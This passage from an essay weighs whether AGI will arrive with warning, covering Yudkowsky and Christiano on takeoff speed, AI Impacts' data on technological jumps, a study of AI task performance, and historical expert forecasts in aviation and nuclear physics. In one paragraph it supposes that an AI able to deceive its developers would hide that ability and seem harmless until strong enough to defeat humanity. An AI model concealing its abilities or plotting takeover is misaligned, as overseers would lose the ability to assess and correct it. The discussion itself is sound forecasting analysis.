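| Probability that AGI is near | Ann (s = 30%) | Ben (s = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any milestone | 10% | 10% |
| After one milestone | 27% | 11% |
| After three milestones | 80% | 13% |

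After the first milestone, Ann is also 81% sure that there was a shortcut, up from 30%. She can therefore agree with everyone who says the task turned out to be easy, while thinking AGI almost three times as likely to be near as she did before. After three milestones she has had a strong warning and Ben has had almost none, though both reasoned correctly from the same events. (If a single narrow method had beaten all three, the milestones would not be independent and Ann should have moved less.)

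Yudkowsky makes a good case that no sign will be conclusive enough to persuade Ann, Ben and everybody else. His argument gives less support to his claim that people will probably stay about as uncertain as they are now until very near the end. That would require the signs to be nearly uninformative even to careful observers, but Yudkowsky himself learned something from AlphaGo. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions can use a rise from 10% to 27% without waiting for Ben to agree.

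### Signs that come too late

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in early 2020 that people could watch for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. He rejected success at Go as a canary because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. His canaries were AI that could formulate its own learning problems, self-driving cars that drove as well as people, AI doctors that could do a doctor's whole job, and an assistant that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He expected that once the first of these appeared, engineers would have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

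The LessWrong reply to Etzioni agrees that progress at games was far from conclusive, but still counts it as evidence. It also accepts that most of Etzioni's canaries would be good signs, but disputes that they would give ample time, because an AI that can do everything a doctor does already has most of what AGI needs, and AGI would probably follow soon afterwards. If making AGI safe takes many years of research, a reliable sign that appears two years before AGI is of little use. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that people would start preparing at once if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years.

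Etzioni's conversational canary was probably the first of his warning signs to appear. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, some people thought the release of ChatGPT resembled an alarm in some ways, because it made the public more aware of what AI could do and was followed by much more attention to AI safety. One commentator in 2023 concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong and the alarm had rung. Someone replied that the concern might last only a year or so, and that people might later dismiss the danger as an old problem from 2023.

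ChatGPT made it more respectable to worry about AGI, which Yudkowsky had thought might happen only shortly before the end, but it did not bring agreement about when AGI would arrive or what to do about it. In 2017 he predicted that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still be objecting that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI models now do both, and sceptics raise other objections. Naam, for example, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

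## The argument that progress is gradual enough to track

Yudkowsky expects people to keep disputing the signs of AGI partly because he thinks the decisive progress will come late and fast. Paul Christiano, who has debated this with him at length, thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. People would then hardly need a warning, because the economy would be growing faster than it ever has.

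### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) claims that a somewhat worse version of AGI should come before AGI itself, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that people should notice it, because its impact would be almost as big. Christiano thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

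Competition makes the argument stronger. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. For AGI to arrive without such a forerunner, every rival would have to miss that opportunity.

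Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. If an AI just short of AGI is like a chimp, it will be little use and give little warning. The step from chimp to human took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year.

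Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for their ability to do science, so small changes that would have made them much better at it could easily have gone unselected. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and they will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky answers that evolution was not selecting humans for science either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants, so a small change in design can make a mind much more general all at once. This shows that such a step exists for brains, but it is weaker evidence about how AI developers will reach that generality, because they, unlike evolution, can sell the intermediate versions.

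### A test in terms of world output

Christiano calls this view "slow takeoff", where takeoff means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The name is misleading because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts summarises, had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, while Christiano's version could be over in a few years. As a test of his view, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles within two.

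World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9% a year, and doubling in four takes 19%. Christiano predicts that the world will pass through growth rates like these before reaching 100% a year, though he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The test is harder to pass than it looks. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple economy in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

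| Years until AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the economy just passes Christiano's test. If AI output quadruples every year instead, and human output grows at 3%, total output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the economy fails the test. AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases. Someone tracking AI output alone could have seen the change coming from the first row, but someone watching only the whole economy would have noticed little until two or three years before AI caught up.

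Yudkowsky doubts that we would see even that much warning in the economy. He expects regulation to keep useful AI off the market, and has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. Daniel Kokotajlo has also argued against using economic growth as the measure, because people could lose control of events to AI before growth accelerated. These are good reasons to watch AI itself rather than world output, but they don't show that AI will improve in jumps.

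### Measuring jumps in years

Christiano's appeal to history can be checked, at least roughly. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, Katja Grace and three colleagues collected records for 37 technological trends, or 38 by some of their own counts. They were looking for discontinuities, which are departures from a past trend, measured in years of earlier progress gained at once. The calculation for a trend that rises in a straight line is

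size of jump = (new record − old record) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the old record

The temperature record for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, is an example. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest such temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, to somewhat over 30 kelvin. In 1987 physicists found a compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that superconducts at just over 90 kelvin. The researchers calculated that this one-year gain of nearly 60 kelvin equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

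They then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the trend. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
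| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
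| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. They were the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), metal pellets that a rocket shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to mean much.

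Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any year, or about 1% over a decade. These jumps still accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The chance of seeing at least one large jump rises with the number of technologies watched, and with 20 independent trends it is about 18% over a decade.

The data have several weaknesses, most of which AI Impacts points out. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Many of the records are unreliable, and deciding which jumps were robust took judgement. The size of a jump can also depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate that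 would have made them infinitely large by about 1870 if it had continued. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

The method also requires an existing record to compare with. AI Impacts excluded cases in which a measure rises above zero for the first time, because the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as an infinite jump. The exclusion is sensible in such cases, but it makes the study less useful for forecasting an ability that no machine has had before.

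### Bombs, superconductors and planes

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano's argument. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from roughly half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They drew on a source of energy that physicists had discovered only at the end of 1938, and they needed a critical mass of material to work. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

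The jump was much smaller when measured by cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during the Second World War, a nuclear weapon cost about as much to make as conventional explosives with the same force. Even with the cost of the Manhattan Project included, the bombs were about as expensive per death as firebombing. They had become about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them. Comparing only costs, however, leaves out the important fact that one plane could now destroy a city.

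People who understood the theory of superconductors had a short warning of the jump in record temperatures. Physicists had taken the standard theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a surprising material for it. The new record was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it suggested that the limit was wrong and that similar ceramics were worth trying. The 140-year jump came the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate.

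AI Impacts found fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace thinks this pattern needs more checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

The transatlantic speed record shows how a jump can come from steady progress. Liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the Atlantic crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Planes gained speed and range each year without affecting the record. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

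Missiles had to produce a jump for a similar reason. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so like a thrown ball it needs a certain speed to go a certain distance. If the Earth were flat and had no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees would cover a distance R at an average ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that got across would be more than twenty times as fast. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 was faster still, at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts suggests that someone could have foreseen this by plotting rocket speeds next to aircraft speeds. Rockets were improving faster, and any rocket with enough range to cross would have to be far faster than an aircraft.

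For a forecaster, a jump in record performance matters less than whether an underlying measure was rising steadily and visibly. Planes and rockets had such a trend, but forecasters of nuclear weapons had almost nothing to plot before physicists discovered fission, and even then some leading experts doubted that fission would be of practical use.

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found that neither had jumped ahead of its past pace by ten years or more. The best chess program's rating rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four or five years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years. Most researchers in the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of the jump would have underrated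 AlexNet's importance.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of recent AI, examined whether AI takes over work in sudden surges or gradually. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, then surges on to longer ones. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at short and long tasks together. The researchers work at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing. Its April announcement of the first results, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), interpreted METR's work as evidence of surges and warned that workers could be caught off guard if the rest of the economy followed the same pattern.

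The researchers began with a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out those in which AI could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples. By July 2026 they had results for 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, attempted each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, though it was only just good enough.

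Of 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher. About half were for work that reached the quality of an average worker's, and 27% were for work better than that. The success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the tasks that involve text.

Task length made surprisingly little difference to success rates. The MIT researchers fitted the same kind of curve as METR uses, and its slope was −0.27, compared with −1.08 when they fitted METR's data. Making a task ten times as long would cut success from 60% to about 53% on the MIT curve and to about 34% on METR's. Newer models succeeded more often, and the improvement was similar at every task length.

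Progress was still fast. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, each doubling in length corresponds to a gain of only about two percentage points in success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, they expect the best models to succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on length. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

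Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons their curve is much flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve, to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, but those errors would typically have to be more than fivefold to explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the tasks differ in kind. METR's tasks are mostly in software and research and have definite right answers, while an office memo can be good enough in many ways.

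This is strong evidence that average performance on written office work rises smoothly. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because each task had to fit in a prompt of about 150 words and each answer in 700. Models never had to use files, deal with colleagues or recover from a mistake made hours earlier, and errors in long projects tend to build up in those parts. The smooth average could also hide jumps. If each task flipped from failure to success at a different time, for reasons unrelated to its length, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise smoothly. Something like this happened with GPT-5, which was reliable on some tasks near its time horizon and almost always failed others. A worker whose main task flipped would find the change sudden, even if it looked gradual across the whole workforce.

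### Crossing a threshold at a steady pace

The main objection to Christiano is that AI can improve steadily and still become dangerous suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about a better benchmark score, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Someone who later found the right measure would see the same rate of growth in both years.

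Chess shows how this works with real ratings. In the Elo system, a player with a rating lead of d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A player with a 382-point lead has an expected score of 90%, and one with a 382-point deficit has an expected score of 10%, so at that pace a grandmaster would go from scoring 90% against the best program to 10% in about 15 years. In practice it took about ten. Grandmasters could therefore ignore the programs for most of the history of computer chess, but became unable to beat them within a single career.

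Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile. Each neutron that splits an atom in the pile releases others, and the multiplication factor k is the average number of those that split another atom. If k is 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than one ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its size. Yudkowsky thinks AI could likewise improve only a little while each improvement leads to slightly less than one more of the same size, but improve faster and faster once each leads to slightly more than one.

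A nuclear pile gives plenty of warning before its reaction becomes self-sustaining, if someone measures how much it multiplies neutrons. Below that threshold, each neutron fed into the pile leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added layers of uranium and graphite, and could work out in advance which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR and AI companies have begun to do.

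Economic incentives may also smooth out a threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the hypothetical example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so they would probably reach it early, with guns that were far better but also far more expensive. Bullet speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and supported mainly by the cost of nuclear weapons. It also doubts that matching humans is a single threshold, since people vary in skill and a machine overtakes them at different times on different tasks.

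Both this reply and Christiano's answer about chimps depend on somebody trying to improve the trait being tracked. AI Impacts' historical data fit this. Features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Usefulness at work should therefore be among the smoother trends in AI. Developers are not trying to improve an AI's ability to deceive them, so Christiano's argument gives less reason to expect that ability to rise gradually. An AI with that ability might also hide it. For example, if its intelligence doubled every six months and it needed to be four times as intelligent to defeat humanity, its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year.

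When the relevant ability is visible, a steady trend can usefully predict when AI will cross a threshold, even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose that AI could run a company's research once its time horizon reached somewhere between a working month, about 170 hours, and a working year, about 2,000 hours. A horizon of 27 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working month in about 10 months and a working year in about 22. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate these horizons 33-fold, that adds five doublings, or another year and a half. With growth this fast, even a large error about the threshold moves the date by only a year or two, but a forecaster who trusts the trend has at most a few years of lead time.

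## What experts said before famous discoveries

People who expect AGI to arrive without warning often cite experts who misjudged their own fields. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility. All three stories have some basis, but what each man knew at the time matters more for forecasting than how wrong he sounds now.

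### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur told the first story himself, at a dinner of the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and that he had avoided predictions ever since. The exact figure is uncertain, because Wilbur later testified in a patent case that he had expected flight to come after the brothers' lifetimes, and Orville remembered him saying a thousand years.

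At Kitty Hawk in the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it sometimes turned the wrong way when they tried to steer. Wilbur judged the glider against his calculations, but Octave Chanute, an engineer who followed everyone's gliding experiments, compared it with other gliders and told the brothers their results were the best anyone had achieved.

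Wilbur also lacked good data, as did everyone else. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and concluded that a standard number in the lift formula was about 50% too high. Their 1902 glider flew well, by December they were writing to engine makers, and a year later they made their first powered flight. Wilbur therefore made his forecast during a low point that lasted a few months at most.

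Outsiders took much longer to learn that the Wright brothers could fly. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* recounts that the brothers let few people watch their early experiments, and that for years many people doubted they had flown at all. In 1908, while Wilbur prepared to fly in public in France, a prominent member of the Aéro-Club explained to people in the grandstand what was wrong with the machine's design.

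### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, made his remark about atomic energy on 11 September 1933 at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. The surviving versions differ in how much he ruled out. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as dismissing atomic energy only "with the means at present at our disposal", which was true in 1933. The report in *The Times*, reproduced in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has no such condition. In a third version, from a 1939 biography quoted in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Rutherford thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which turned out to be false.

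Rutherford was talking about an experiment by his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the energy spent for each unit released was

(100 million × 1 million) / 17 million ≈ 6 million

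Rutherford was right that this method would not be a practical source of energy. He did not know of a process in which each reaction would set off the next, though he came close to describing what it would need. In a lecture in January 1936, the year before he died, he said slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could find a way to make them in quantity with little energy.

*Advent calendar #23* summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford publicly hoped that nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. But he had expressed doubts in public since at least 1914, and according to a 1923 newspaper report,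 *The Power of the Atom*, he doubted that anyone could harness the atom to do people's work. The known methods of releasing the energy were inefficient, which seems enough to explain his view.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element which absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction in a large enough mass. If every neutron led to two more, a single neutron would become 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, after 80 generations. That is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

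Szilard told this story on tape around 1960, and historians dispute the exact timing. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article notes that the newspaper report mentioned using neutrons to transform nuclei. The patent applications he began filing in March 1934 are better evidence of what he was thinking. They show that he had the idea of a chain reaction but no element that would work, so other physicists had good reason to be unenthusiastic. His main candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had the wrong mass for helium, and parts of the scheme relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist.

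Szilard himself eventually lost hope. In the last days of 1938, after another candidate, indium, had failed, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent he had assigned to it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nuclei were splitting, a process physicists soon named fission. A month after his request, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard it.

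Hahn and Strassmann were looking for something else when they discovered fission. Badash and colleagues explain that in four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei give off only small particles, so people who expected atomic power hoped for more efficient versions of known processes. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but she didn't test the idea and almost nobody took it up. Fermi's group in Rome was already splitting uranium that year without knowing it. According to a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi missed the fragments because he had covered his sample with a thin sheet to block ordinary radiation. Paul Scherrer in Zurich detected fragments from thorium but thought his Geiger counter was faulty.

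### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi made his remark around the beginning of February 1939, when physicists knew about fission but still had to find out whether a splitting nucleus released spare neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had agreed with Rutherford in 1933, asked Fermi about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, Fermi called them a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it could kill you.

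Yudkowsky's essay presents this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, three years before Fermi produced one. That is fair to the number, but Fermi gave it before anyone had detected neutrons from fission. He did not lack imagination, either. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, mentions an account in which Fermi estimated the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. By late February he was telling a science writer that a chain reaction was certainly possible, and by mid-March groups in New York and Paris had found the neutrons. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that useful power would be fifty years away, but admits he has no citation.)

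Szilard and Fermi disagreed about how to respond to a small probability of a nuclear chain reaction, though Szilard had no measurements that Fermi lacked. Weart quotes Szilard's recollection that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Even after physicists had found the neutrons, they could not tell whether ordinary uranium would sustain a chain reaction. That depended on whether the product of three quantities was greater than 1, and the best designs would turn out to reach only about 1.1. Physicists could measure each quantity to within about 20%, so the error in the product was about

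√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 35%

A measured value of 1.1 could therefore have meant anything from failure to easy success. Fermi later joked that optimists tended to get high values and pessimists like himself low ones. He solved the problem by building larger piles of graphite and uranium, which let him measure the product directly and made the precise forecast of 1942 possible.

Experts also misjudged the atomic bomb. Niels Bohr argued in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb, the rare form of uranium that slow neutrons split, would take a country's entire effort. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, while others had been thinking of tons. Hardly anyone had done this calculation because separating the material seemed impractical.

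### Predictions that came true

In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of three unknown elements. Chemists found gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. He had predicted an atomic weight of 72 for germanium, close to the modern value of 72.6. But the discoveries came sooner than he expected, and he said in an 1889 lecture that he had never hoped to live to report them. He also predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist.

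Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, in 1916. Twenty years later he briefly thought he had proved that they did not exist. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet that somebody would detect them before 2000, and he lost. By 2010 physicists estimated that a planned set of upgraded detectors would find about 40 mergers of neutron stars a year, but said the number could be anywhere from 0.4 to 400. The upgraded detectors picked up their first wave, which came from two black holes, in September 2015, almost as soon as they were running.

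Physicists had a theory of the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not know the particle's mass. In a 1975 paper, John Ellis, Mary K. Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos apologised for not knowing it and advised against large experimental searches. Later calculations showed that either the Higgs or some other new physics had to appear at energies the Large Hadron Collider could reach. From then on, the date of discovery depended mainly on when engineers finished the machine and how fast it collected data.

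### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took about forty. They had some reason for confidence, because their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. But they had started with problems that people find hard, and many tasks that people find easy, such as recognising a face, turned out to be much harder for computers.

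Fusion power has a similar history. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then a head of British nuclear research, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from fusion. Within months his colleagues found that they did not. In December 2022 an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers used about a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released.

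Some fusion forecasts were more careful. In 1976, American planners projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 at the highest level of spending and no plant at the lowest. Funding later fell below even the lowest level, so nobody learned whether the projected dates were realistic.

### Hilbert's three problems

In a lecture in Göttingen around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly ranked three unsolved problems. He hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself, and thought the youngest people in the room might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved. But he said nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

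The story comes from Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970), which relies on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was a student in the audience. Hilbert had at least written in 1900 that he considered the problem of 2^√2 very difficult. By 1930 Siegel and Rodion Kuzmin had each solved it by extending a method of Aleksandr Gelfond's. Fermat's Last Theorem followed in 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, exactly the reverse of Hilbert's order. (He may still have been right about Fermat, since a twenty-year-old at the lecture would have been about 94.)

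According to Reid, recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis had made Hilbert optimistic. He could not tell how much work remained, and he did not foresee Gelfond's method. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a similar mistake in 1924, when he expected people to reach the moon before they could release useful amounts of atomic energy.

### How selection and hindsight distort the record

People remember Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was fifty years away because he flew two years later. Suppose experts say that each of 200 hoped-for inventions is at least twenty years away, and they are right about 190. A writer looking for embarrassing quotations will find the ten mistakes and ignore the rest. If the experts had been wrong about 100, the writer could still have chosen ten, so readers can't tell from the list how often experts are wrong.

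Rutherford's remark is better remembered than others from the same years. Badash and colleagues describe the views of scientists from 1933 to 1938, and roughly as many were hopeful or open-minded as were dismissive. Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had said in 1934 that all anyone needed was a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them. He was right, though he had no idea when someone would find one. Some optimists were right that useful atomic energy was possible but wrong about how to get it. Ernest Lawrence, for example, hoped to get it by improving the aim of particle accelerators.

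Picking out successful predictions afterward can also make people look prophetic. Novels about the future contain many dates, and a few will be nearly right by chance. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which impressed Szilard, dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and the real discovery came in January 1934. The novel also put a world war with atomic bombs in 1956.

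Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely various outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while readers he had told that the British won put it at well over half. Hindsight can also distort memory, and the stories about Wright, Szilard, Fermi and Hilbert all come from people who already knew the outcome when they told them. Of the most repeated anecdotes, only Rutherford's appeared in print within days.

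### What experts foresaw, and how far ahead

| Discovery | What somebody had worked out beforehand | Time until the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, scandium and germanium | Their main properties, in 1871 | 4, 8 and 15 years |
| Gravitational waves | The theory, in 1916 | 99 years |
| Higgs boson | The theory without the mass, in 1964 | 48 years |
| Powered flight | A glider that people could control, in 1902 | about 1 year |
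| Nuclear fission | An untested suggestion, in 1934 | 4 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | The principle, in 1933 or 1934, and a suitable element, in early 1939 | 8 or 9 years, then under 4 |

These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often experts predict discoveries correctly, but they suggest that experts can know what a discovery will be without knowing when it will come. Mendeleev, Einstein and the Higgs theorists knew from theory what to look for, yet the wait ranged from four years to 99. Experts who had only a goal, as Simon did, could be wrong by decades even when the goal was reachable. In 1922 the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would certainly harness atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century, which was probably as accurate as anyone could be at the time.

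The date of a breakthrough became easier to forecast once the remaining work was mostly building and measuring, and the people doing that work were usually the first to know it was close. In 1903 the Wrights had good reason to expect success, while the *New York Times* suggested that flight might be a million years or more away.

Fission surprised nearly everyone, but people soon saw what it made possible. Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that fission could not happen. Within hours he had seen the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. The magazine *Science News Letter* connected fission with explosives in February 1939, six and a half years before Hiroshima, although wartime secrecy later hid the work. Much of that delay came from having to separate uranium and build reactors on an industrial scale. If AGI depends on one missing idea and the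 computers to run it already exist, the time between the discovery and AGI could be much shorter.

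## How scored forecasts of technology and AI have done

A fairer way to measure how often experts are right is to score every forecast on a list written in advance, since quotations chosen after the event can't show their success rate. Researchers have scored several long lists of technology forecasts this way, and more recently forecasts about AI.

### Large surveys of experts

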